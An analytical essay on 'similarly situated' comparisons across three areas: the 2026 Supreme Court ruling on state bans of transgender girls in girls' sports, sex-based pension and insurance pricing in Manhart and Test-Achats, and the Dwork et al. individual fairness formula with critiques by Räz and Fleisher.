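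B.P.J., whose birth sex is male, has lived as a girl since third grade. B.P.J. took puberty blockers, which suppress the hormones that set off puberty, and later estrogen, and so never went through male puberty. In 2021, shortly before B.P.J. started sixth grade, the school principal said the new law barred B.P.J. from the girls' cross-country and track teams. B.P.J. sued, and court orders allowed B.P.J. to compete while the case went on. The Idaho plaintiff, Lindsay Hecox, went through male puberty, began taking hormones in college, and tried out for the women's track and cross-country teams at Boise State University.

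### Three lists of facts

West Virginia's law sorts students by one fact, their biological sex, which it defines by "reproductive biology and genetics at birth". It bars male students from girls' teams in contact sports and in any sport where coaches select players for skill.

The plaintiffs accepted sex as the starting point for assigning teams but asked for an exception for transgender girls who had taken puberty blockers or hormones. They argued that this treatment removes the physical advantage that justifies separate teams. Sotomayor considered a narrower exception, for transgender girls who receive treatment and have never gone through male puberty.

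From 2016 until the ban, the state itself had used a longer list of features. A transgender student could join the team matching their gender identity if the school judged that competition would still be fair. If a rival school objected, the board of the state's athletic commission considered the student's age, athletic experience, strength, size and speed, and the nature of the sport.

| Student | Sex, as the law defines it | Sotomayor's version of the exception | State policy before the ban |
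|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender girl who never went through male puberty, like B.P.J. | Not on the girls' team | On the girls' team | Depends on the review |
| Transgender woman who began hormones after male puberty, like Hecox | Not on the girls' team | Not on the girls' team | Depends on the review |
| Boy who identifies as male and is weaker than most girls | Not on the girls' team | Not on the girls' team | Not on the girls' team |

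Judges on both sides used the phrase "similarly situated" but compared students on different features. When the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for B.P.J. in 2024, Judge Toby Heytens wrote that the law "requires treating students differently even when they are similarly situated", as Courthouse News reported. He compared B.P.J. with other girls on physical advantage. Kavanaugh quoted an older ruling that "the sexes are not similarly situated in certain circumstances". In Kavanaugh's view, the one feature that counts is sex, and B.P.J. differs from the other girls in that respect.

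### Intermediate scrutiny

B.P.J. relied on two laws. One was Title IX, a 1972 statute that forbids sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money, though regulations from 1975 allow separate teams for each sex. B.P.J. did not seriously contest that "sex" in Title IX means biological sex, and all nine justices rejected the Title IX claim. They differed only on whether to settle the word's meaning for good, which Jackson thought unnecessary and probably mistaken.

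The justices divided over the Constitution's equal protection clause. American courts review laws that sort people at three levels of strictness. Most laws survive if the sorting is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, while laws that sort by race almost always fail. Laws that sort by sex face a test in between, called intermediate scrutiny. The state must have an important goal, and the use of sex must be "substantially related" to it, meaning that a person's sex is a good enough guide for pursuing that goal.

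Both sides agreed that safety and fair competition are important goals, and that sex is a good guide for most students. The test does not settle whether a rule passes when it fits most people but not a small group that officials could easily identify.

### General differences and individual cases

The plaintiffs conceded that schools may exclude boys from girls' teams without measuring them, even though some boys are no taller, stronger or faster than a typical girl, because the rule responds to a general difference between the sexes. Kavanaugh saw no reason why the Constitution should require schools to examine transgender girls but not these boys. In his view, the rule has to fit its goal closely enough overall, but not for every person. He allowed that a state might lose if its goals did not apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people the rule covers.

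In a footnote, Kavanaugh imagined two boys of the same size, strength, speed and jumping ability, one of whom identifies as male and the other as female. The plaintiffs' rule would force a school to admit the one who identifies as female to the girls' team and let it turn the other away. Because the two are physically alike, he concluded that the rule depends partly on gender identity.

He also thought exceptions would be unworkable. A judge would need to work out what the drugs had done to each athlete's body and then compare that athlete with other males and females in the same sport. Small or slow boys who identify as male might demand exceptions too. And in sport, giving one athlete a medal or a place on the team usually means another misses out.

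Sotomayor accepted that a state may generally sort athletes by sex, but she argued that earlier rulings required judges to ask whether such a rule made sense for a distinct subgroup. In *Caban v. Mohammed* (1979), the Court considered a New York law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, block the adoption of their children. Caban, who was as close to his children as their mother was, won. In *Lehr v. Robertson* (1983), a father who had never formed a relationship with his daughter challenged the same law and lost. Sotomayor concluded that a state may rely on sex only where doing so serves its goal. She read *United States v. Virginia* (1996) the same way. Virginia argued that the harsh training at its military college did not suit most women, but the Court still ordered a remedy for the women who wanted the training and could do it.

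Kavanaugh answered that the Court in *Caban* had used the father's circumstances to illustrate how broad the law was, not to grant him a personal exception. He admitted that the *Lehr* opinion describes *Caban* roughly as Sotomayor did but called the description incorrect. He relied more on *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), which upheld different citizenship rules for the children of American mothers and fathers and said that a sex-based law need not achieve its aim in every instance. Sotomayor pointed out that fathers in *Nguyen* could qualify by taking one of three simple steps, while B.P.J. had no way to qualify. Both can cite language from the earlier cases, but none of those cases involved a rule whose fit with its goal depended on a disputed medical question.

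Sotomayor replied to the example of the two boys that the state wants to remove the athletic advantage that comes from being born male, not every advantage. A short boy still has the male advantage, so he has no claim to an exception. Her reply makes the source of a student's strength matter rather than the amount, and it works well for the ordinary small boy. It works less well for a boy who identifies as male but, because of a medical condition, never went through male puberty. If puberty is the source of the advantage, he lacks it just as B.P.J. does, and Sotomayor did not say whether a school could turn him away. If it could, eligibility depends partly on gender identity, as Kavanaugh said.

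The plaintiffs' rule could still be reasonable, because gender identity might matter for reasons other than strength, such as the harm of exclusion. B.P.J.'s mother said that playing on boys' teams would isolate and stigmatize her child. But a rule that gives weight to that harm is no longer based on physical advantage alone.

On workability, Sotomayor said her approach covered only readily identifiable groups, not anyone with an unusual body. A state could still refuse an exception if it would endanger the state's goal, or perhaps if it cost too much to administer. West Virginia's old policy does not prove that individual review can work, because the trial court found no record of any transgender student playing school sports in the state before the ban.

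### The competing evidence

Two experts gave evidence in the West Virginia case. B.P.J.'s expert, an endocrinologist at Mount Sinai, said that testosterone in the blood is the main known biological cause of the average gap between men's and women's athletic performance. He compared people with B.P.J.'s treatment to women with complete androgen insensitivity, who have XY chromosomes but cannot respond to testosterone and have no athletic advantage. The state's expert, a professor of exercise science at the University of Nebraska at Kearney, said that boys already outperform girls before puberty, that puberty widens the gap, and that hormone therapy after male puberty does not remove it.

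Only the claim about the years before puberty directly concerns B.P.J., because Hecox is the one who had hormone therapy after male puberty. The trial judge ruled for the state without deciding which expert was right. Sotomayor wanted the case sent back to him to decide that, and said that West Virginia might well have won.

Kavanaugh drew instead on a policy that the International Olympic Committee adopted in March 2026, two months after the justices heard the case. Under the policy, a genetic test will determine who may compete as a woman from the 2028 Games onward. The IOC's *Policy on the Protection of the Female (Women's) Category in Olympic Sport* (2026) puts the male advantage at elite level at 10 to 12 percent in most running and swimming events, at least 20 percent in most throws and jumps, and sometimes over 100 percent in sports that depend on explosive power. The figures come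 from a working group of specialists whose names the IOC has not released, and some of the evidence is unpublished. The figures are based on elite male and female athletes, so they do not cover anyone who took puberty blockers as a child.

In the same document, the IOC says that boys have a small lead over girls before puberty, that this lead almost always exceeds the margin of victory, and that no evidence shows an early transition removes it. The IOC also makes an exception for athletes with complete androgen insensitivity, the condition that B.P.J.'s expert used as his comparison. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that males have surges of testosterone in the womb and in infancy as well as at puberty. An athlete with the condition responds to none of them, while a child who takes blockers at ten has already had the early ones. There is little evidence on whether those early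 surges matter much for sport.

Some researchers have found no sex difference in fitness before puberty, while others have found boys ahead in strength, running speed and endurance, according to *Sex‐based differences in swimming performance in 10‐years‐old‐and‐under athletes*, a 2024 paper. The paper describes it as unclear whether inherent differences affect competition at that age. Even a consistent gap would not show how much of it comes from biology and how much from boys getting more practice and encouragement.

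There is more evidence about adults who transition after male puberty. *Biology and Management of Male‐Bodied Athletes in Elite Female Sports* (Handelsman and Bermon, 2025) concluded that even complete and lasting suppression of testosterone leaves an unfair physical advantage. Bermon works for World Athletics, which governs track and field. *Governing transgender athletes in global sport*, a 2026 review, reports more uneven effects. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, falls to the usual female range within about four months, while muscle and strength often remain higher after three years. *Longitudinal Performance Changes in Transgender Women Athletes* (Harper, Blagrove and colleagues, 2025) found that nine runners' race times rose by an average of 14.6 percent after hormone therapy. That is somewhat more than the gap between men and women that the IOC reports for running, but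 the sample was small and the runners' training had also changed.

B.P.J. won the state's girls' shot put title in 2026 and came fourth in the discus. Opponents of inclusion can reasonably point to the result, but one athlete's success is not enough to distinguish any advantage due to male biology from the effects of talent and long hours of practice.

### Three questions in one case

Part of the difficulty is that the case joins three questions that people can answer separately.

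One disagreement is about which feature counts. If separate teams exist to offset the effects of male puberty, sex is a proxy for puberty, and the proxy may fail for B.P.J. If they exist so that female athletes can compete only against one another, sex is itself the relevant feature, and the evidence about hormones is irrelevant. Kavanaugh listed both descriptions of the states' purpose. Sotomayor objected that the second is circular, because it restates the rule as its own purpose. The IOC's definition of fairness has a similar problem. The IOC considers a competition fair when the athletes are alike in whatever defines the category, such as age in an age group. Like the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, this leaves open which categories to create, so the IOC must justify its choice with its evidence about performance.

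People can also disagree about how fine the categories must be. Someone could believe that male puberty is the relevant difference and still prefer to sort athletes by sex, because schools can check sex easily and would struggle to verify a child's medical history. Such a rule misclassifies some people, as a minimum driving age does, but courts have been less tolerant of these errors when a rule uses sex, even where sex is an accurate predictor. Sotomayor cited the law professor Mary Anne Case, who found that nearly every sex-based rule the Court struck down in the late twentieth century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". Kavanaugh answered that sport is different because the law expects officials to ignore sex in most jobs and schools, while everyone agrees that they may consider it in sport.

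Sotomayor accused the majority of treating transgender girls as numerous enough to threaten girls' sports but too few for the Constitution to protect. The charge is not quite fair, because Kavanaugh said that even one such athlete would put particular girls at a disadvantage. But if harm to one displaced girl matters, harm to one excluded transgender girl does too, and counting the people affected will not settle which harm should weigh more.

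Kavanaugh thought legislators should decide when scientists disagree. He relied on *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court upheld limits on medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria (the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity and birth sex differ) and told judges to be cautious where the medicine is uncertain. Sotomayor replied that the Court had applied its most lenient test in *Skrmetti*, and that a law sorting by sex requires judges to examine the evidence for themselves. She noted that Idaho's legislature had cited a researcher who later asked the governor to veto the bill because, she said, lawmakers had misrepresented her work. Sotomayor also pointed out that US college and Olympic officials changed their policies after a presidential order threatened schools' federal funding. The IOC's change is harder to attribute to the order, because its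 review began earlier, in September 2024.

The majority's answer about categories meant it did not have to settle the scientific dispute. Kavanaugh wrote that the states would win even if the plaintiffs were right about the effects of treatment. The ruling therefore does not establish that transgender girls who never went through male puberty have an advantage, and a legislature that came to believe they have none could change its law.

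### Whether schools may include transgender girls

The Court decided that states may exclude transgender girls from girls' teams, but it expressly left open whether schools may include them. According to *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes* (Bomboy, 2026), 29 states restrict participation by law or policy and 21 do not.

The Trump administration holds that Title IX forbids schools to let transgender girls play on girls' teams, and it has sued California, Maine and Minnesota over policies that allow it. A federal judge dismissed the California suit at the end of August. According to Law360's *Calif. Beats DOJ's Challenge To State Trans Athlete Policy*, the judge found that the Supreme Court's ruling does not bar such policies and that the government had not given the state notice of the condition on its funding. Justice Neil Gorsuch had used a similar argument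 for the other side in *B.P.J.*, to defend the bans. He wrote that Congress must state clearly what it expects in return for federal money, and that nothing in Title IX clearly requires schools to admit transgender girls to girls' teams.

ABC News' *Judge tosses Trump lawsuit against Maine over transgender athletes* (2026) reported that on December 2 a federal court dismissed the suit against Maine as well. Girls who object to competing against transgender athletes have filed their own suits. One appeals court let such a suit proceed without ruling on its merits, and another rejected one because the athletes had not shown that the policy was intended to discriminate.

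## Sex in pensions and insurance: Manhart and Test-Achats

In the school sports case, the Supreme Court let states sort students by sex because the sexes differ on average. An insurer could make the same argument about lifespans or car accidents, often with better data. Yet American judges have barred employers from charging women more for a pension, and European judges have ended insurance prices that depend on sex. Both courts excluded sex even though it predicts well, and neither doubted that women live longer on average.

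An insurer cannot know which of its customers will crash or die early, so it sorts them into groups and charges each member the group's average cost, plus a margin. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all aged 22, buy car insurance. The men make 100 claims a year and the women 60, at €3,000 each. If the insurer prices the sexes separately, each man pays €300 before the margin and each woman €180, although at least 900 of the men claim nothing. If it prices them together, everyone pays €240. If 400 of the women then give up their cars, the remaining drivers make 136 claims and the price rises to €255. Insurers call this adverse selection and cite it as a reason to price groups separately.

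Separate pricing is based on actuarial fairness, the idea that people should pay in proportion to their expected cost. On this view, two customers are alike if the insurer expects them to cost the same.

### Manhart

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension plan that paid the same monthly pension to retired men and women of the same age, salary and length of service. The Department calculated that its 2,000 female employees would on average live a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees, so a woman's pension would cost more. It therefore made women contribute 14.84 percent more than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on sex discrimination in employment.

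Justice John Paul Stevens accepted the Department's figures but relied on the wording of the statute, which protects "any individual". Many women die sooner than the average man, and those women had given up part of their pay for years of pension they would never receive. He wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disadvantage someone it does not fit. He also pointed out that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one, and that Title VII could not be read to allow different pension deductions by race.

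The Department replied that if women paid no extra, men would subsidize them. Stevens agreed that they would, to some extent, but he saw nothing unusual in this because better risks always subsidize worse ones in group insurance. Single workers help pay for the pensions of married workers' spouses, and the fit help pay for the medical care of the unfit. He thought that only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another. The Department was also inconsistent, because it charged men and women equally for a death benefit that is worth less to people who live longer, so women had been subsidizing men.

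Chief Justice Warren Burger, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, dissented. He called the ruling itself discriminatory, "this time favorable to women at the expense of men". He argued that an employer has no excuse for relying on the average woman's strength, because it can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but that nobody can test how long she will live. He concluded that sex-based tables treat each woman as individually as the facts allow.

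This is the strongest point against the majority, but Burger overstated it when he called sex the only objective feature that could reliably support a cost difference. Stevens had noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespans, and an employer can ask who smokes. Burger answered that sex reflects all such causes, known and unknown. That is true of the average lifespan for each sex, but a woman who smokes heavily is less likely to outlive men than a woman who has never smoked.

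The two sides also disagreed about who was comparable. In a footnote, Stevens compared one woman's contributions, $18,171 with interest, with the $12,844 that "a similarly situated" man would have paid. The two had the same salary and service, but the Department did not consider them alike because the man would probably die sooner.

The justices refused to order refunds because they feared that sudden debts would harm pension funds. Stevens added that an employer could still give all its workers equal sums and let them buy pensions on the open market, where insurers could pay women less per month. Burger found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) narrowed this option by forbidding employers to offer such unequal pensions through outside companies. Title VII covers employers, however, and most American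 states still let car insurers consider sex when setting prices.

### Test-Achats

European law went further, because it reached private insurance. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from varying individual premiums and benefits by sex in new contracts from December 2007. Governments could opt out where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to *Gender in insurance market*, an article by the consultancy Oxera, all of them opted out for products such as life insurance and annuities, and almost all for others such as car insurance. Belgium opted out for life insurance only. The consumer organization Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

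The Council of the European Union, which had passed the directive, doubted that men and women were comparable when their risks differed, and argued that the opt-out merely let governments treat different situations differently. In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, holding that the purpose of a measure determines who is comparable under it. In insurance, the directive was meant to make premiums the same for both sexes, and its preamble described the opt-outs as exemptions from that rule, so the directive was based on the assumption that men and women were comparable. Since an exemption with no end date could defeat that purpose indefinitely, the court declared it invalid from December 21, 2012.

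This is the purpose test that Tussman and tenBroek proposed, and it has the same weakness. The judges held the Council to its existing aim of equal premiums but did not explain why that aim was right, so the ruling does not establish that people with different expected costs are alike in any deeper sense. The Birkbeck blog post *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex* makes a related complaint, that the Court upheld a principle without a clear social purpose.

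The fuller argument came from Juliane Kokott, the advocate general, who advises the judges before they rule. Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, accepted that insurers have to predict costs from groups, but objected to grouping people by sex. She argued that a health insurer would not be allowed to charge by skin color, even though it might predict skin cancer, and she saw no reason to protect people less against distinctions of sex. In her view, sex, like race, is inseparable from the person and beyond their influence. She also thought that work, diet, smoking and family circumstances strongly affected lifespan, and that insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for them because it was easy to record.

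### Equal cost or unchosen averages

Actuarial fairness requires an insurer to charge each person the average cost of their group, but it does not settle which facts define the group, and so who counts as alike. A 22-year-old woman with a powerful car has one expected cost if the insurer knows only her age, another if it also knows her sex, and a third if it also knows her car's engine. Each is a correct average for a different group. Stevens cited a study of the years around 1950 in which married men of 20 could expect to live ten years longer than divorced ones. The Department did not charge by marital status, though it charged women extra because of a smaller difference in life expectancy.

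Defenders can reply that an insurer should use every fact that improves its predictions at reasonable cost. This rule is clear, but it would let insurers use race again wherever race improved their predictions. An insurer that could predict perfectly would also charge each customer exactly what she was going to claim, which would no longer be insurance. Insurance is meant to pool some unequal risks, so efficiency and custom have to settle how much pooling there should be.

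On the opposing account, nobody should be treated according to the average of a group they did not choose. Age is a hard case for this account because nobody chooses their age. Insurers charge young drivers more, and Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, observes that people do not regard this as unjustified discrimination, since the higher price reflects the risk of claims. Yet a careful 19-year-old driver pays for other teenagers' crashes, just as a careful man once paid for other men's crashes.

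Kokott answered that everyone passes through different ages. Someone who pays more at 19 pays less at 45, so pricing by age need not disadvantage anyone over a whole life. A man charged more for being male, however, never moves into the cheaper group. This argument works reasonably well for car insurance, though a person who learns to drive at 40 escapes the surcharge and one who dies at 25 never gets the lower price.

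But Kokott's answer changes the principle. Sex is now objectionable because it is permanent as well as unchosen. An inherited heart condition is also both, yet life insurers in many countries may charge more for it. Excluding sex but not the heart condition therefore requires a further reason. Kokott supplied one by comparing sex with race, and a legislature supplies one by listing protected traits. Public opinion does not quite match the lawyers' view, since survey respondents in five European countries disliked both sex and age as pricing factors.

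### The right to be treated as an individual

Stevens's argument was also about treating people as individuals, and philosophers have asked what that would mean. Statistical discrimination is judging a person by the patterns in a group she belongs to, and it does not require prejudice or false belief. Hinsch imagines an employer who hesitates to promote women because more women than men leave demanding careers for family reasons. An ambitious woman who has never considered leaving tells him not to judge her by her group.

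In "We Are All Different" (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued that her complaint cannot be against generalizations as such, because evidence that seems purely personal relies on them too. An insurer can use a driver's past accidents to predict future ones only because people with past accidents tend to have more. He proposed that we are treating people as individuals when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not.

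On this view, the Department's fault was that it considered sex but not smoking or health, which it could also have asked about. Had it asked, it could have kept sex in the calculation. An insurer that must ignore sex would then treat its customers a little less individually than before, which is nearly the opposite of what Stevens concluded.

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal scholar and philosopher Benjamin Eidelson based the idea on respect for a person's autonomy instead. He argued that we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and should not predict her choices in a way that belittles her capacity to make them. This better explains why the ambitious woman feels insulted. The employer has overlooked what she has done with her career and treats her future decision as already determined by her sex.

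Eidelson's account applies less strongly to pensions, because a long life is only partly a matter of choice and predicting one demeans nobody. It fits car insurance better, since driving is conduct. Even there, an insurer could satisfy him by giving proper weight to a man's own record while still using sex in the formula. Neither philosopher's account supports a complete ban, and the same difficulty arises with scores that predict reoffending, in which being female often lowers the score. A ban is better justified by a public decision that sex should not determine what people pay, even when it predicts cost. Stevens came close to saying this when he called fairness between classes a matter of policy for legislatures.

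### Premiums and proxies after the ban

The British government expected the European ruling to raise young women's car premiums by as much as 25 percent and to cut men's by about 10 percent. Newcastle University (2016) reports a study by the price-comparison site GoCompare of 7 million quotes from the year after November 2012. Premiums fell by £146 overall but rose by £9 for women aged 17 to 20, the only group to pay more. Young women's premiums therefore rose by about £155 relative to the average. The figures do not separate the effect of the ban from that of other changes that year. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), the government's review, found little data and relied mainly on interviews. It concluded that premiums had since stabilized and that insurers had found new ways to measure risk, including devices that record how a customer drives.

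Such devices come close to Kokott's aim of measuring conduct instead of inferring it from sex. Other facts, however, can act as proxies for sex. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, studied about 38,000 policies that a German car insurer had sold in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women, while women in their early seventies paid €37 more than comparable men. Men also drove more powerful cars, so a car's power could act as such a proxy.

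If an insurer deletes sex and recalculates, the weight on engine power absorbs part of the effect of sex. The economists showed this with invented data in which two correlated facts affected cost. When they dropped one, the weight on the other rose from about 4.0 to 5.2. To prevent this, they used a method from Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The insurer first calculates the weights with sex included, so that the weight on engine power reflects only its own effect. It then uses the same average value for sex in everyone's price, based on the proportions of men and women among its customers. These prices predict claims slightly less well, and the insurer still has to record every customer's sex.

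The two methods gave nearly the same prices for most ages but diverged for the youngest and oldest drivers, especially young women. These calculations use old prices, so they show what insurers could have done after 2012, not what they did. British men still tend to receive higher quotes than women. In *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, an article by the consumer organization Which?, the head of one comparison site attributes this to differences such as mileage, occupation and convictions.

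The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right" (quoted in Aseervatham and colleagues). Engine power qualifies because powerful cars cost more to insure whoever drives them. But the guidelines set no method for deciding how much weight engine power should have, and that weight determines how far it acts as a proxy for sex. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI saying it expects insurers to watch for bias in their data and results, but the opinion did not change the guidelines.

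Some American states give more weight to results. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories, and the models they build with it. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlate with a protected trait, people with that trait fare disproportionately badly, and the harm exceeds what the link to insurance costs can justify. In October 2025, the state's insurance regulator extended the duty to check for such effects, which already applied to life insurers, to car and health insurers. By contrast, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral practices with unequal effects, though states do most insurance regulation.

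## A mathematical rule for treating similar people similarly

The judges in *Manhart* and *Test-Achats* ruled only on sex and left employers and insurers to choose most of the other features they used to make predictions. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a formula meant to cover every feature at once. They were worried by a Wall Street Journal report that a tracking network sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 groups, using facts such as their browsing and shopping, and that the company used the groups to decide which cards to show. A company could steer members of a minority toward worse cards this way without asking anyone's race.

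"Fairness Through Awareness" argues that deleting race from the data fails as a remedy because months of browsing history contain proxies for it. Ignoring group membership can also cause mistakes. Suppose the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance. An employer who ignores culture and hires only from finance gets the best students of one group and the weaker students of the other.

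The other remedy is statistical parity, which requires a company to choose the same share of each group. A hostile company could meet this requirement by choosing the least qualified members of a minority, then later cite their poor results as a reason to choose fewer of them. The totals would look fair, but the company would have wronged the qualified people it passed over. Dwork and colleagues called this strategy a self-fulfilling prophecy and concluded that a test of fairness should compare individuals, an approach now called individual fairness.

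### The formula

A decision rule M is fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the treatment the rule gives person x, expressed as the chance of each possible outcome. For example, a rule might give an applicant a 70 percent chance of a loan.

The similarity measure, d, assigns a number to each pair of people. A value of 0 means the two are alike for this decision, and a value near 1 means they are very different. The number must be the same in either order, and it must be 0 when a person is compared with themselves.

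D measures how differently the rule treats the two people. It is half the sum of the gaps between their chances of each possible outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this equals the gap between their chances of a yes. If one applicant has a 0.7 chance of a loan and another has 0.5, D is 0.2. Under the formula, a rule may treat two people differently only up to the degree that they differ.

Many rules meet this condition, including any rule that gives everyone the same chances. The decision-maker picks the one that best suits its aims, and a computer can find it by a standard method, linear programming. Two lenders could therefore use the same similarity measure for opposite purposes, one looking for customers with good credit and the other for customers with poor credit.

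The formula relies on chances because definite answers almost always break it. If a state licenses drivers at 16, a teenager's chance of a license jumps from 0 to 1 overnight, although she has hardly changed. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) proved in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that, more generally, where people differ by small degrees, a rule that gives only definite answers must somewhere separate two people who are almost identical. A committee that follows the formula will therefore sometimes have to draw lots, and two people who are alike may still get different results.

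Dwork and colleagues gave no recipe for d, partly because they distrusted the company making the decisions. The company may choose M to serve any aim it likes, but if it also chose d, it could declare any two customers different. They wanted a regulator to impose the measure, or a civil rights organization to propose one, and they wanted it to be public so that people could dispute and improve it. Ideally, d would record who is truly alike. In practice, they expected it to be "society's current best approximation to the truth", and they admitted that justifying a measure was one of the hardest parts of their scheme. The mathematics works the same way whatever numbers a regulator puts in, so the standard comes from outside it, as Westen said of the maxim.

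### The scholarship again

Ana, Ben and Cai are competing for one scholarship. They scored 82, 82 and 90 at schools that averaged 60, 80 and 88. The distance d1 between two students is the gap between their scores, divided by 20. The distance d2 is the gap between their margins over their school averages, also divided by 20. Rule 1 gives Ana, Ben and Cai chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 of winning, and Rule 2 gives them chances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table compares the two distances with the gaps in chances under each rule.

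| Pair | d1 (scores) | d2 (margins) | Gap under rule 1 | Gap under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ana and Cai | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ben and Cai | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Rule 1 satisfies d1 because none of its gaps exceeds the distance in the d1 column. It breaks d2 because Ben and Cai are identical under d2, but the rule gives Cai three times Ben's chance. Rule 2 satisfies d2 but breaks d1, because Ana and Ben are identical under d1 but get different chances.

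No rule that favors anyone can satisfy both measures. Under d1, Ana and Ben must have the same chance of winning the scholarship, and under d2, Ben and Cai must too. A committee that has to award it must therefore give each of them a one-third chance, using neither the exam nor the schools to choose among them.

The committee must also decide how much each difference should count. Under d1, it may not simply award the scholarship to Cai, who has the highest score, because that would create a gap of 1 between applicants' chances of winning, and the formula allows only 0.4. If somebody has to win, the committee can give Cai at most a 0.6 chance. Dividing the score difference by 8 instead of 20 would let Cai win outright. The committee can't determine from the exam whether a one-point difference in score should allow a gap of 5 percentage points or 12.5.

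The formula does help with compromises, because a small disagreement about the weight changes each student's chances only slightly instead of deciding who wins. When the committee subtracted a quarter of the school average from each score, Cai won, and when it subtracted a third, Ana won. If the committee instead uses the same adjusted scores, divided by 20, as a similarity measure and favors the leader as far as the formula allows, the chances at a quarter are 0.45 for Cai, 0.40 for Ana and 0.15 for Ben. At a third, they are about 0.47 for Ana, 0.40 for Cai and 0.13 for Ben.

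### What a measure lets through

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) uses two extreme cases to show how much the formula's strictness depends on d. If d is 0 for every pair, everyone is alike, and only a rule that treats everyone identically counts as fair. If d is 1 for every two different people, and the data contain something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, any rule counts as fair, because no gap in chances can exceed 1. A committee could then award the scholarship by hair color. Real measures lie in between, but Räz thought that the more facts about each person a measure counts, the fewer people are alike under it, and the less the formula forbids.

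Even a sensible measure leaves loopholes, because the formula limits how far apart two people's chances can be but not who gets the higher chance. Under d1, the committee could give Ana and Ben chances of 0.45 each and Cai 0.1. Cai, who has the best score, would then have the worst chance, and the committee would still satisfy the rule.

Räz also found a subtler trick, which he called folding. Suppose an employer has fair suitability scores for its applicants, from 0 to 100. It reverses the scores between 60 and 70, so that 60 stays at 60 but 70 becomes 50, and lowers every score above 70 by 20 points. No two applicants end up further apart than they started, so the new scores still satisfy the formula. But someone who earned 70 now ranks below someone who earned 55. If most of the applicants between 60 and 70 belong to one minority, the employer has put that group's weaker candidates ahead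 of its stronger ones, which is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues meant to prevent. The drawback for the employer is that folding also moves applicants who earned more than 70 closer to those who earned less than 60.

An obvious fix is to require that better-qualified people never get worse chances. Räz thought such fixes were too piecemeal, since not every decision involves a ranking. As an ideal, he suggested directly specifying the fair treatment of each person, taking everything into account. That would close the loopholes, but anyone who could do it would not need a mathematical rule.

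### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) went further, arguing that the formula cannot define fairness. He imagined a university that rejects every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, yet the applicants who could have done well have a fair complaint. Defendants would also have a fair complaint if the makers of a crime-prediction score raised everyone's predicted risk by the same amount for no reason.

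One reply is that these wrongs are something other than unfairness, such as injustice. Fleisher answered that a rejected student who called the policy unfair would be using the word correctly. Dwork and colleagues could also reply that they never meant the formula to be used alone, since a university has its own reasons to admit good students. That reply helps only where the decision-maker loses something by being too harsh, and officials who overestimate a defendant's risk may lose very little. These examples don't refute the more modest view that a fair rule must satisfy the formula but may need to do more.

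Fleisher's next objection is that choosing d requires a moral judgment. Two universities might each use software trained on their past decisions. At one, admissions staff used to prefer white applicants, and the software has learned to do the same. Its predictions are accurate because admitted Black students face racism on campus and later in the job market. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, since the test may be biased and these students have less access to coaching. Each university can choose a d under which its own software satisfies the formula. Anyone who thinks one university acts worse than the other has made a moral judgment about race before choosing d. Fleisher concluded that the formula is circular as a definition, and he also warned that a measure built from human judges' opinions could inherit their biases.

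He considered the reply that the formula is still a good way to collect moral judgments and apply them consistently, and found it promising. This reply is also close to what Dwork and colleagues had in mind when they asked for a public measure. They discussed colleges that add points to disadvantaged students' scores, and they were willing to build such adjustments into d. The objection therefore weakens some supporters' claim that the formula defines fairness more than it weakens the proposal itself.

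Fleisher's last objection, if it succeeds, would rule out a correct measure for some decisions. Suppose two applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still cannot choose. Fleisher thought this reasonable, because 20 points do not settle how community service compares with scientific talent.

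Suppose that d gives each applicant's distance from an ideal student. If the committee's indecision means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from the ideal both before and after the retest, then Claire's distance has not changed. But she is now a slightly better applicant, so her distance must have shrunk. No set of distances can satisfy both conditions. Fleisher inferred that an accurate similarity measure cannot exist where values have no common scale.

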